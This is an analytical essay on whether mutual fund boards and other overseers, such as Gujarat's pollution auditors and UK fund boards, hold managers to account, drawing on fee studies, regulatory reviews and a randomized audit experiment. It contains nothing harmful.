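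An investor with $1 million in a fund that charges 1% a year would save $5,000 a year by moving to a similar fund that charges 0.5%. Staying and campaigning successfully for a cut to 0.5% would save the same amount, minus the cost of the campaign. In an ordinary company, a successful campaign could raise the share price at once and let an activist sell at a profit, but a mutual fund investor benefits from a lower fee only while the money stays in the fund.

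This reasoning applies to large investors as well as small ones, and it holds even if most funds are overpriced, as long as there is one good alternative. In 2010 some funds that tracked the S&P 500 share index charged as much as 0.7%, while Vanguard and Fidelity offered similar funds for less than 0.2%. Investors who don't know enough to switch are also unlikely to organize a shareholder campaign. Morley and Curtis knew of no significant campaign over fees or performance at any mutual fund since 1940.

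Their best evidence comes from closed-end funds, which have almost the same rules on boards and voting but don't buy back shares on demand. Investors in these funds often contest votes, but most do so for a reason specific to closed-end funds. The shares often trade for less than the value of the fund's holdings, and an investor who forces the fund to liquidate can keep the difference. The comparison shows that fund investors will contest votes when they can profit from it, but not that these contests make directors better at negotiating fees.

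Shareholders' ability to leave easily also protects the adviser if a board tries to dismiss it. Shareholders must approve the replacement's contract, and by then many of those who disliked the old adviser have left. Those who remain are mostly satisfied or not paying attention. Getting enough of them to vote is also expensive. One fund group spent about $20 million on a single round of voting. The makeup of the remaining shareholders weakens the industry's claim that they have chosen their adviser, because some may have forgotten that they own the fund.

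If enough investors leave expensive funds, competition may keep fees down whatever the board does. But investors who stay get little help from those who leave, and some can't leave easily. Employees saving through a workplace retirement plan, for example, can usually choose only from funds offered by one or two companies, so they need an effective board more than other investors do. Yet people with such indirect holdings also have little power or incentive to vote or sue, as Tucker points out in a published response to Morley and Curtis.

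### What a long run of approvals proves

If even good boards rarely refuse to renew the adviser's contract, decades of approvals are weak evidence that a board is captured, meaning that it serves the adviser instead of the investors.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a capable board refuses 1 renewal in 100 and a captured board refuses 1 in 1,000. The chance of fifty approvals in a row is then about 61% for the capable board (0.99^50) and 95% for the captured board (0.999^50). Fifty approvals are therefore only about 1.6 times as likely from a captured board, and should raise a 50% estimate of the chance of capture to about 61%. It would take about 250 approvals in a row to raise the odds of capture tenfold, but a single refusal would lower them tenfold.

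The result depends heavily on how often a capable board would refuse. In the table, only that rate varies, and the captured board's rate stays at 1 refusal in 1,000.

| How often a capable board refuses | Chance that it approves fifty in a row | Odds of capture after fifty approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.5% | 185 times higher |
| 1 in 20 | 8% | 12 times higher |
| 1 in 100 | 61% | 1.6 times higher |
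| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | Unchanged |

Buffett expects a good director to look for alternatives regularly, which implicitly puts his argument near the top of the table. The industry's argument belongs near the bottom, and both sides can keep their opinions after looking at the same fifty approvals.

These calculations also treat each approval as independent evidence, but real approvals often aren't independent. One board may renew dozens of funds' contracts with the same adviser at a single meeting, and a board that was content last year will probably be content this year. An outsider may then learn little more from fifty approvals than from one. Newer overseers have even shorter records. If a committee at an AI company had approved a dozen models, those approvals would multiply the odds of capture by only about 1.1, at the rates in the first example.

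We can learn more from many boards together than from one. Suppose 5,000 funds' contracts come up for renewal every year for ten years, and half the funds have capable boards that refuse 1 renewal in 100. Those boards alone would produce about 250 refusals. The real number seems to be far smaller, so either capable boards are uncommon or they refuse much less often than 1 time in 100. We can't tell which from the total, because the drawbacks of dismissing an adviser give even a very good board a reason to avoid it.

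#### Telling a rubber stamp from an unused threat

The more favorable explanation for the low count is that advisers give way before boards have to refuse. They would do so only if they believed a board might refuse. If the SEC was right that dismissal is unrealistic, and Morley and Curtis are right that shareholders would probably side with the adviser, the threat of dismissal can't explain many concessions. Boards may still have influence through smaller refusals. A board that rejects a fee increase keeps the same manager at the same fee, so it risks far less than one that ends the contract. Counts of rejected or reduced increases would therefore be more useful than counts of dismissals.

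It would also help to know whether concessions go to the funds that need them. If boards bargain on investors' behalf, fee cuts and changes of portfolio manager should be more common where fees are high or returns are poor for reasons within the adviser's control. They should also occur in funds whose investors can't easily leave, where competition gives the adviser less reason to make concessions. Another test is whether advisers offer their boards better terms after a board at another company fires its adviser, which would mean that the threat of dismissal also affects funds that don't carry it out.

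The most direct evidence would come from comparing the adviser's first proposal, the directors' questions and objections, and the final contract across a large number of renewals. When directors found something wrong, a board with real influence would change the terms in some cases, while a rubber-stamp board would leave them almost unchanged. The comparison would still miss advisers that lowered their first offer because they expected resistance. The documents also normally stay in the board's files unless they come out in a lawsuit or an investigation.

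## Whether board independence and directors' pay are linked to fund fees

If boards win concessions in private, as the fund industry says, investors should pay less in funds with stronger boards. Economists have tested this since the 1990s by comparing fees across funds, usually using the expense ratio, the share of a fund's assets that goes each year to the adviser's fee, marketing and other running costs. They use regression, a statistical method, to estimate how fees differ between funds with different boards after allowing for other differences, such as the funds' size and investments. A regression can only allow for differences that researchers have measured, so it may link a certain kind of board to low fees without showing that the board caused them.

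### Counting funds or fund families

*Board structure and fee-setting in the US mutual fund industry* (Tufano and Sevick, 1997) studied the boards of the 50 largest fund sponsors in 1992. Fees were lower where boards were smaller, had a larger share of independent directors, and had members who sat on many of the sponsor's other boards. The study also found some evidence that fees were higher where independent directors were paid relatively more.

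The finding about independence is weaker than it looks, because most fund families have a single board for all their funds. If the founder of a family with 100 funds happened to favor both low fees and independent directors, counting each fund separately would treat that one coincidence as 100 independent observations.

Spatt (2006), in *Literature Review on Independent Mutual Fund Chairs and Directors*, a memo from the SEC's chief economist, warns that Tufano and Sevick's results depend on this choice. Ferris and Yan (2007), in *Do independent directors and chairmen matter?*, report that the link between independence and fees was not statistically significant when each family counted once, so chance could easily explain it. Del Guercio, Dann and Partch (2003) found the same for closed-end funds.

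### The SEC's 2004 rule

After the trading scandals of 2003, the SEC decided to require more independent boards. Its *Investment Company Governance* (2004) explained that advisers could often dominate a board because they had a "monopoly over information about the fund" and frequently controlled the board's agenda. Funds that relied on any of ten commonly used exemptions from the 1940 Act would need an independent chair and a board that was at least 75% independent. Their independent directors would have to meet on their own every quarter and be authorized to hire their own staff.

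The requirement for an independent chair was the most disputed part of the SEC's rule. Opponents argued that an outsider wouldn't know enough to lead the board, and that a chair from the adviser could more easily get information from the firm. The SEC replied that managers could still sit on the board and advise it, but that the person with the final say over the agenda shouldn't have divided loyalties. Some critics also wanted proof that independent chairs raised returns or lowered costs. The SEC conceded that the evidence was "limited and conflicting", and said it was also relying on its own experience and on benefits other than performance.

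The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, sued, and Palmiter summarizes the litigation. In June 2005 a federal appeals court found that the SEC had the authority to make the rule but had not adequately considered its costs, or the alternative of requiring funds to disclose whether their chair was independent. The SEC readopted the rule that month. In April 2006 the court vacated it, again because of the SEC's treatment of costs, but held back its order for ninety days so that the SEC could seek more public comment. The court never decided whether independent chairs are good for investors.

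The SEC didn't revive the rule, but many boards appointed the independent chairs it would have required. Surveys cited in Fund Directions' *Two decades after SEC tried to require them, independent board chairs are everywhere* found independent chairs on 43% of boards in 2004, 56% in 2006 and 70% in 2022. One reason was legal protection. A lawyer who advises boards told Fund Directions that fund advisers had realized an independent board's decisions were much easier to defend in a lawsuit or an SEC examination. A board that appoints an independent chair for this reason may not bargain any harder over fees.

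### Whether independent boards had lower fees

Ferris and Yan tested the premise of the rule on 448 fund families, which held about 97% of the industry's assets. Most of their board data came from the funds' last filings in 2002, before the scandals broke. Their regressions controlled for fund size and age, family size, past returns, type of investment, and whether the fund tracked an index or served institutions.

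They compared the funds in four ways. The first counted every fund separately. The second compared funds within each investment category and averaged the results. The other two counted each fund family once, one weighting all families equally and the other giving larger families more weight. The table converts their estimates into basis points. "Predicted pay" is what directors would normally earn given the number of funds they oversee, the family's assets and the number of independent directors.

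| Method | Independent chair | Share of independent directors 10 points higher | Directors earn twice their predicted pay | Five more directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every fund separately | +1 | +1 | +7 | +10 |
| Within investment categories | −1 | −2 | +5 | +9 |
| Each family once | −3 | +2 | 0 | +11 |
| Each family once, weighted by size | −4 | +2 | +1 | +10 |

None of the differences linked to an independent chair was statistically significant. A higher share of independent directors was significantly linked to higher fees, but only in the first comparison. Ferris and Yan concluded that their results cast doubt on the SEC's rule.

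Their data can't rule out a useful effect, however. When each fund family counts once, the 95% confidence interval for an independent chair runs from fees about 14 basis points lower to about 8 higher. Ferris and Yan also tried to isolate differences between boards that fees hadn't caused, using facts such as the fund family's age and whether its management company was publicly traded. That estimate was too imprecise to exclude a difference of 40 basis points in either direction.

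Board independence also varied little across the funds. The average fund's board was already 76% independent, and three-quarters of funds had boards that were at least 68% independent. The comparison may show that going from 70% to 80% makes little difference, but it is much weaker evidence about going from 40% to 80%.

The link between board size and fees was significant in all four comparisons, but it may have more to do with how companies sell their funds. When Ferris and Yan left out marketing fees, funds with five more directors had fees only 1 to 4 basis points higher, and the difference was significant only when they counted each fund separately. Spatt points out that the study doesn't control for how funds reach investors. Funds sold through brokers often have higher marketing costs, and if they also tend to have larger boards, board size may not be the reason for their higher fees.

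#### Following funds over several years

*An Empirical Examination of Mutual Fund Boards* (Meschke 2019) found that funds with an independent chair charged 12 basis points less than other funds between 1995 and 2004. That is $12 a year on a $10,000 investment, or about an eighth of the typical fund's fee in Ferris and Yan's sample. Ferris and Yan's data don't rule out a difference of this size, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

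According to Spatt, a 2006 draft of Meschke's paper found that funds lowered their fees when they adopted an independent chair. Following funds over several years gives better evidence than comparing different funds at one time, but pressure after the scandals could have led a fund group both to appoint an independent chair and to cut its fees.

The breakdown of the fees makes it harder to attribute the lower total fees to the chair's bargaining. In the draft, funds with independent chairs had lower total and marketing fees, but their management fees, which the board negotiates in the yearly contract review, were higher on average. A larger share of independent directors was associated with slightly higher total fees but lower management fees. It was also associated with higher fees in the first part of the period and lower fees after 2001. If independence had a simple effect on bargaining,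 the results should be more consistent.

Meschke also found that funds with more independent boards or independent chairs had lower returns. Lower fees don't leave investors better off if returns after fees are also lower. But the draft covers returns only from 2002 to 2004, which is too short a period to show much about a board's effect.

Suppose an independent chair adds 0.12 percentage points a year to a fund's returns, and the returns of otherwise similar funds vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. Researchers would then need about 27,000 independent yearly results from funds with independent chairs, and as many from funds without them, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. SEC (2006), a companion memo to Spatt's review, examined this problem formally. The Investment Company Institute (ICI), the fund industry's trade association, replied that the existing tests were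 much stronger than the memo implied, and that weak tests were no basis for requiring independent chairs. Both arguments have some force, since failing to detect a benefit doesn't prove that there is none, but it doesn't support a costly requirement either.

Fidelity, a large fund company, paid for a study by Bobroff and Mack that seemed to show that funds with independent chairs performed worse. The study looked back up to ten years at 55 large fund families and classed 14 of them as having independent chairs. The SEC's staff checked the filings and found that only 3 of the 14 had had independent chairs for the whole period. Much of the study therefore compared funds that had the same kind of chair. The study found no reliable difference in expenses.

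#### Where independence seems to matter more

The effect of board independence is clearer in specific decisions than in average fees. Spatt cites Khorana, Tufano and Wedge, who found that more independent boards tolerated less underperformance before merging a fund into another, but only when at least 90% of the directors were independent. Mergers are easier to study because a board either merges the fund or keeps it. But they are not always made for investors' benefit. Palmiter complains that boards let fund companies merge poorly performing funds into successful ones, which removes bad records from the list of funds they advertise.

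Legal independence can also be a poor measure of actual independence. In another study that Spatt describes, Kuhnen found that boards choosing an outside firm to manage a fund's investments tended to favor firms with more past business ties to the directors. Funds with better-connected managers had higher sales charges and worse performance.

All these studies measure who sits on the board without measuring what its members know. The SEC hoped that an independent chair would weaken the adviser's control over information, but a new chair may still receive the same information from the same people. One lawyer told Fund Directions that some of the toughest chairs come from the adviser, because "they know where everything's buried".

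Even the more favorable estimate is small compared with the overall decline in fund fees. ICI's *Trends in the Expenses and Fees of Funds, 2024* (2025) reports that the average expense ratio of equity mutual funds fell by 62% between 1996 and 2024, to 0.40%. That is a drop of about 65 basis points, more than five times the 12 basis points that Meschke found for independent chairs. ICI attributes the decline mainly to a shift toward funds that don't charge sales commissions.

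### What directors earn

In Ferris and Yan's sample, independent directors earned an average of $32,650 in 2002, although the median fund family paid about $14,000. Pay was higher for directors who oversaw more funds, in families with more assets, and on boards with more independent directors.

The 28 families that regulators later charged in the trading scandals paid much more, about $115,000 per director. Most of this gap reflects the number of funds their directors oversaw, an average of 62 compared with about 19 in the whole sample. Pay per fund was close to $1,800 in both groups. Large families could pay even more. Palmiter reports that T. Rowe Price raised its independent directors' pay for 2005 from $150,000 to $190,000, and its independent chair's pay from $215,000 to $290,000.

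Directors' workload has grown too. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, cites an industry survey showing that the average independent director oversaw 26 funds with $7 billion in assets in 1994, and 57 funds with $116 billion in 2014. But another fund from the same adviser adds less work than the first, since the funds share staff, systems and service providers.

The people who set directors' pay need some idea of what is reasonable. The Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *Mutual Fund Director Compensation* (2024) presents an annual pay survey by the consultancy Management Practice, and says that pay must be fair to both shareholders and board members, whose workloads are increasing. As with advisers' fees, comparing directors' pay with the average does not lower the average.

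#### Two explanations for the link between pay and fees

Several studies have found that funds with better-paid directors charge higher fees. One explanation is what economists call rent sharing, in which directors share in the adviser's gains. A well-paid director may not want to risk the seat by fighting over the fee, and an adviser that is happy with its fee has little reason to object to generous board pay. The other explanation is that complex funds cost more to run and need directors with more skill and time. The Independent Directors Council says pay may depend on the size and complexity of the funds.

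Directors' pay is too small an expense to explain much of the link with fees in large fund families. In 2002 a board's independent directors together earned about $200,000 on average, while the average family had about $12 billion in assets. Their pay was therefore less than a fifth of a basis point of assets, although it could be several basis points in a very small family.

Ferris and Yan controlled for workload by using only the difference between directors' actual and predicted pay. Directors who earned twice their predicted pay oversaw funds that charged 5 to 7 basis points more in the first two comparisons, but the link almost disappeared when each fund family counted only once. This is a serious weakness, because boards and their pay differ mainly between families. Even the comparison within investment categories probably overstates the strength of the evidence, because the same well-paid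 board may oversee a stock fund, a bond fund and a money market fund, and so count once in each category.

Marketing fees also explain part of the link. Without them, the differences in the first two comparisons fall to 4 and 2 basis points. This could mean pay and fees are both higher in fund families that sell through brokers. But Meschke's draft controlled for how funds were sold and still found higher fees where directors earned more than expected.

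Fricke (2013), in *Board compensation, holdings and mutual fund expense ratios*, used 598 funds in 2003 to test explanations other than rent sharing for the link between directors' pay and fund fees. Directors might earn more because they live where salaries are high or come from well-paid professions, and funds might charge more because they earn better returns. The link held in these tests, which Fricke takes as further support for rent sharing. Local salaries and professions are sensible controls for the value of a director's time, but they don't measure how difficult a particular fund is to oversee.

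The trading scandals provide only weak evidence of rent sharing. In Ferris and Yan's full sample, a family whose directors earned twice their predicted pay had about three times the odds of facing charges. Complexity could also explain some of this link, because the abuses often involved international funds and the regressions didn't control for the types of funds a family offered. The link was no longer statistically significant in a smaller sample of 124 families, which matched each family that had an independent chair with one of the same size that didn't.

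The evidence is consistent with rent sharing but doesn't establish it. The most useful missing control is the adviser's profit on each fund. Where directors earn more, the adviser's costs should be higher if complexity explains the link between directors' pay and fund fees, and its profit margin should be higher if directors share in the adviser's gains. Advisers give boards these figures during the yearly review but rarely publish them. Another approach would be to vary pay at random, as researchers have done with auditors but not with fund directors.

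#### Directors who serve many funds

Directors' pay rises with the number of funds they serve. Sharing one board across a whole fund family could help investors by giving the board more bargaining power, but its directors may also have less time for each fund and more to lose from a conflict with the adviser.

*Board Overlaps in Mutual Fund Families* (Hornstein and Sisli Ciamarra, 2016) examined 3,948 US equity funds in 2007. Funds that shared more of their directors with other funds in the family had similar total fees but higher marketing fees. Their families also shifted performance from low-fee funds to high-fee ones more often, which benefits the management company at the expense of some investors. Hornstein and Sisli Ciamarra argue that directors in effect serve both the investors and the company that appointed them, and that the company has more influence because it supplies their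 information and watches them more closely.

*Independent Directors and Favoritism* (Lai, 2016) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In funds from the 55 largest sponsors between 2002 and 2008, independent directors who sat on several boards in the same family seemed to lower fees, and there was less shifting of performance between funds. The two studies used different samples and measured shared directors differently, so it is hard to say which is right. Their data are the newest in any of these studies, but boards and fees have both changed a good deal since 2008.

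### Directors' own investments

Directors who invest in the funds they oversee pay the same fees as other investors, which might give them a reason to bargain harder. Some fund companies encourage this investment. Franklin, for example, required its directors to put a third of their pay into its funds.

Cremers, Driessen and colleagues (2008), in *Does Skin in the Game Matter?*, compared the returns of large equity funds with the amounts their directors had invested. Funds in families where independent directors had invested little returned about 2.5 percentage points a year less than expected. Higher fees explained only a small part of the shortfall.

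One possible reason is that directors know which funds will do badly and avoid them. Cremers and colleagues tested this by comparing the funds each director owned with those the director did not own. If directors had inside knowledge, the funds they owned should have done better, but they didn't.

This result fits more easily with the idea that ownership makes directors more attentive. Suppose a fund does well if at least one of its five directors invests in it, and each director picks half the funds at random. When one director skips a fund, there is a 1 in 16 chance that the other four skip it too. The funds a director skips would therefore do almost as well, on average, as the funds they own, even though funds with no investing directors do much worse.

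But a well-run company might both produce good returns and expect its directors to invest, which would create the same pattern even if ownership had no effect on directors' behavior. Cremers, Driessen and colleagues (2005) acknowledged in an earlier draft that they couldn't rule out such an unobserved cause. The draft covered only two and a half years of returns. It also found that directors' investments were associated with better returns only where the directors' pay was low, which fits the idea that high pay weakens a director's motivation. The introduction to the 2008 version no longer reports this result.

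*Directors' Ownership in the U.S. Mutual Fund Industry* (Chen, Goldstein and Jiang, 2006) covers more than 2,400 funds and finds only a weak link between directors' investments and later returns. About two-thirds of directors owned shares in funds they oversaw. They tended to own more in funds where monitoring was likely to be more valuable, such as actively managed funds and funds with riskier investments. If directors already invest most where their ownership is most useful, a simple comparison of returns may miss the benefit.

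Most directors have too little invested in the funds they oversee to have much financial reason to fight over fees. Chen and colleagues found that the average director had about $267,000 invested across all the funds they oversaw. A fee cut of 12 basis points on all of those funds would save that director about $320 a year, or 1% of the average director's pay in Ferris and Yan's sample. A director who might lose the seat by demanding the cut would be risking far more money than the cut would save them.

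## What happened when overseers' pay, selection or information was changed

Comparing existing boards can't establish cause, because nobody assigns boards to companies at random. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all companies earn 10% on their assets and the other half earn 6%. The weaker half hire more outside directors, who raise the companies' return to 7%. Companies with more outside directors still earn three percentage points less than the others, so a simple comparison would make outside directors look harmful, even though they helped every company that hired more of them.

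Companies may also choose the boards that suit them. If outside directors are less useful where a business is hard to understand, such businesses will tend to have fewer of them, and companies with many outside directors will also tend to have businesses that are easier to understand.

Better evidence comes from cases where someone else changed the conditions overseers worked under. Researchers in India changed who chose and paid pollution auditors, US rules required some companies to add outside directors, and the UK's financial regulator required fund managers to do the same. Only the researchers in India chose at random who would be affected.

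### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to both the factory and the state regulator. Auditors who file false reports can lose their license, and an audit firm can work for the same factory for at most three years in a row.

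These safeguards didn't work well. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that factories paid about $480 for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around $800. At that price, some auditors probably didn't take all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

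Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They put 233 plants in the treatment group and left the other 240 under the old rules. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each treatment plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, whatever the report said.
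- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old rules. The auditors of those plants didn't know this might happen. The researchers could then compare reported and actual pollution in both groups. The table shows their estimates.

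| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

At plants whose wastewater gets no further treatment, an understatement of 0.3 standard deviations in one common measure of water pollution is about 60 milligrams per liter, twice the legal limit.

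The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit. Under the old system, 73% of their readings for airborne particles were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without attracting attention. Under the new system, the share fell to 39%, but only 14% of the re-checks were in that range, so some false reporting continued.

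Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when working under the new rules, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the change.

#### Whether the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group. The drop was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

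The average is sensitive to a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated drop shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had reason to think the extreme readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because nearly all the reduction came from plants far above it.

The regulator's penalties explain this pattern. Closure warnings and orders to cut off a plant's power made up less than 10% of its responses when its own inspectors found pollution above the limit but less than 1.5 times as high, and more than 70% when they found pollution above ten times the limit. Honest audits therefore mattered most to the plants that faced the harshest penalties. If the regulator had never punished anyone, more accurate reports might not have changed anything at the plants.

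#### Which part of the package worked

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four parts, because every treatment plant got all four. Reported pollution in the treatment group had been falling through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, while the other group's reports stayed flat. This suggests that paying for accuracy had its own effect. But the pay change wasn't randomly assigned, and the set of auditors also changed between the two years.

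The evidence for the re-checks is weaker. Toward the end of the trial, auditors who had recently been re-checked reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realized that someone might check those plants too.

Higher pay alone was probably not enough. According to Duflo and colleagues, an honest audit cost about $520 more than the old kind, but auditors' pay rose by only about $420, so the average auditor would have earned more by taking the higher fee and continuing to invent readings. Re-checks without random assignment would also have been weak, because plants would still have wanted to hire lenient auditors. These arguments are plausible, but they come from economic reasoning rather than the trial's comparisons.

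The researchers tentatively estimate the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300, using assumptions they call strong. They followed the plants for only two years and warn that the colleges doing the re-checks could eventually collude with the auditors.

Gujarat's auditors are more like the consultants and compliance officers who inform a fund board than like its directors. They supply information to a regulator that can refuse things, but they can't refuse anything themselves. The trial is therefore better evidence about how to make an overseer's sources reliable than about how to make directors tougher.

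### US companies forced to add outside directors

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals, required the audit committees of listed companies to consist entirely of independent directors. New stock exchange rules also required a majority of each board to be independent. Some companies already met these standards and others had to change, so researchers could study the effect of outside directors on companies that hadn't chosen to add them.

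In *When are outside directors effective?*, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) used these rules to test whether outside directors help more when it is easier to learn about the company. Their theory is that outside directors are more willing than insiders to oppose the chief executive but know less about the business. If they can learn about it easily, the benefit of their independence should outweigh the board's loss of knowledge, but if they can't, they may push the company into bad decisions.

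The researchers could not directly observe how hard it was for a director to learn about a company, so they used the forecasts of stock analysts, who are also outsiders. They assumed that information was easier to get where more analysts followed the company, where those analysts forecast its earnings more accurately, and where their forecasts were closer to one another. They combined the three measures into an index. Because large companies attract more analysts, they used the difference between the number of analysts following a company and the number expected for its size.

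*When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2007 draft) compared changes between 2000 and 2005. About 36% of the companies it studied did not meet the audit committee rule in 2000, and these companies raised the share of outsiders on their boards by about 11 percentage points more than the rest. The study used only the part of each board's change that was predicted by whether the company met the rule in 2000. A company that added outsiders because its profits were falling would therefore not distort the estimate, as long as its profits were unrelated to whether it met the rule in 2000.

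The next table gives the draft's estimates for a 10-point increase in the share of outsiders, equivalent to replacing one insider with an outsider on a ten-person board.

| Measure of performance | Where information was cheap | Where information was costly |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly operating profit as a share of assets | 2.9 points higher | 3.9 points lower |
| Market value relative to assets | 19% higher | 31% lower |
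| Total stock return over the five years | 88 points higher | 69 points lower |

Across all companies, the effect on performance was not statistically significant. Benefits at some companies seem to have canceled out harm at others, which could explain why earlier studies of board independence found so little. The published version reports the same pattern of better performance where information was easy to get and worse where it was hard to get.

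#### Reasons to doubt the size of the effect

The draft's estimates are hard to take at face value, because few business decisions have effects that large. The average company in the sample earned about 15% on its assets, so a gain of 2.9 percentage points would mean that one new outsider raised profits by nearly a fifth. The draft also estimates that where information was easy to get, a board's change from insider to outsider control added 387 percentage points to the company's five-year stock return.

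One possible reason is that the draft's equation includes the cost of information only in combination with the change in the board. Most companies were adding outsiders in those years, including many that already met the rules. If companies that were hard to analyze did badly between 2000 and 2005 for an unrelated reason, such as the collapse of technology shares, the equation could attribute part of their decline to their new directors.

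The companies that had to change may also have been unusual. Kay and Vojtech (2015), in *Corporate governance responses to director rule changes*, point out that these companies had kept boards without independent majorities while other companies were increasingly moving to independent majorities, and probably had characteristics that made them prefer such boards. Sarbanes-Oxley also changed the rules on accounting, auditors and disclosure. If these changes affected companies differently depending on their boards, the comparison would mix their effects with those of the new directors.

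The direction of the result is more credible than its size. The direction was the same for all three measures of information cost. It was also the same when the researchers used the exchanges' majority rule instead of the audit committee rule, though the result was weaker. The direction also fits models in which independence is worth less when the overseer knows less, including the friendly-board model, where executives tell a stricter board less.

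Companies' own choices support the same conclusion. In 1996, according to the draft by Duchin and colleagues, the share of outside directors was 6.9 percentage points higher at companies where information was easy to get than at companies where it was hard to get. By 2005 the difference had shrunk to 2 points. If companies had been matching their boards to how easily outsiders could understand the business, the new rules reduced that matching.

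Anybody can look up a mutual fund's returns and fees, so a new independent director can quickly learn whether the fund is expensive or has done badly. The adviser's costs and profits are much harder to establish. The result from ordinary companies would therefore suggest that outsiders are more useful for spotting a poor fund than for judging a fair fee.

### The UK's rules on fund boards

Until 2019, UK fund managers did not have to put independent directors on the boards overseeing their funds. Most of these boards are the management company's own, so they are less separate from the manager than US fund boards are. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the industry, began studying competition among fund managers in 2015.

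In its 2016 interim findings, the FCA said that fund boards lacked independence and did not seem to challenge managers effectively on value for money, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *FCA asset management market study*. Many boards, for example, never compared what ordinary investors paid with what the same manager charged pension funds and other large clients. In its final findings, the FCA added that boards could lack the authority to question the commercial strategy of the group they belonged to, according to Mondaq's *Asset Management Under The Spotlight*.

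In its *Asset Management Market Study Final Report* (2017), the FCA also found signs that investors were paying too much. The managers it sampled had average profit margins of 36%, and charges for actively managed funds had barely changed in ten years. Large clients paid lower rates as they invested more, but retail funds of the same size didn't seem to get the same reductions.

The FCA at first favored boards with a majority of independent members and an independent chair, according to Osborne Clarke's *FCA Asset Management market study*. Its final rules were much milder, requiring independent members to make up at least a quarter of the board and to number at least two, according to the FCA's *Asset management market study* page. Even so, the trade publication Funds Europe reported an estimate that the industry would need 480 new independent directors within a year. A partner at the accounting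 firm PwC told the publication that independent directors didn't guarantee good governance and might only add to costs.

From September 2019, boards also had to assess every year whether each fund's charges were justified, and publish their conclusions. They had to consider the quality of service, performance, the manager's costs, economies of scale, market rates, what the manager charges for comparable services, and whether some investors pay more than others for much the same units. The assessment is similar to the US section 15(c) review, but British investors can read more about the result.

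#### What the regulator found later

The FCA visited 18 fund managers between July 2020 and May 2021. Its *Authorised fund managers' assessments of their funds' value* (2021) reports that most lacked the arrangements it thought they needed to comply with the rules on assessing value. Many of the independent directors didn't understand the rules well and didn't question how their firm's executives had approached the assessment.

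Some firms had designed assessments that were very hard to fail. One treated a 40% profit margin as normal and looked further only at funds that earned materially more. Others judged actively managed funds against a goal of long-term growth. Since markets were rising, such a fund could pass while doing worse than the market it was supposed to beat. Another firm identified savings from a fund's growth and gave them to the company managing the investments, without getting any more service in return.

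Many firms cut some fees, most deeply for investors who had bought directly from the manager. But they scrutinized outside administrative services more closely than investment management and distribution, which are usually the largest costs and are often paid to companies in the same group. US-owned firms tended to have better information on costs, which the FCA linked to their long experience preparing figures for section 15(c) reviews. A legal duty to supply information seems to have had some effect, at least on what firms could measure.

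The FCA visited 14 other managers between November 2022 and March 2023. Its *Authorised fund managers’ assessments of fund value 2023* (2023) found that most boards were by then getting better information, but some ignored it or explained it away when they made decisions. Most firms' independent directors still did not provide enough challenge. Some had been so closely involved in gathering and analyzing the information that they could no longer question it. Others thought they were entitled to take it at face value.

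When boards cut fees, they typically did so by only a few basis points, though this still saved investors millions of pounds in total. They almost always made the cuts because competitors charged less. No firm cut a fee in response to poor fund performance. Some boards told the FCA that more senior committees elsewhere in the group set the fees and that they had little influence, even though the rules made the boards solely responsible for deciding whether the fees were justified.

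The FCA later decided to ask for less detail in the published reports and proposed this in June 2025, as the law firm Macfarlanes notes in *FCA proposals for assessment of value reporting*. It kept the assessments themselves, and many people see the rules mainly as a way to improve governance, not disclosure, according to Linklaters' *FCA simplifies AoV reporting requirements but maintains rigorous standards*.

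#### Why the British evidence is weaker

The rules applied to every manager at once, so there were no similar British funds without them to use as a comparison. Some of the fee cuts would probably have happened anyway, because managers also faced new European rules on disclosing costs, and the FCA had made it easier to move investors into cheaper units. Independent directors and yearly assessments also began at the same time, so it is impossible to say what either would have done alone.

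The two reviews are also difficult to compare. The FCA visited different firms each time, and the second group had been able to read its criticisms of the first. Its staff judged the quality of the directors' challenge against the FCA's own standards and had no numerical measure like the repeated pollution readings in Gujarat.

The reviews do have one advantage over the statistical studies of US funds, because FCA staff could look at the information a board received and ask why it reached its decision. They found cases where the board had good evidence of a problem and approved the fee anyway. Better information can't fix that, and a study that measured only fees and the number of independent directors would not have detected it.

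### When decisions are few and harm is hard to measure

An overseer at an AI company may face only a few major decisions a year, which makes occasional spot checks much less useful. With a 20% chance of a re-check on each visit, a Gujarat auditor who invented readings on ten visits would have had about an 11% chance of never being re-checked on any of them (0.8^10). At the same rate, a company that misreported the tests for a single model would have an 80% chance of escaping a re-check. With so few decisions, the overseer would need to check most or all of them.

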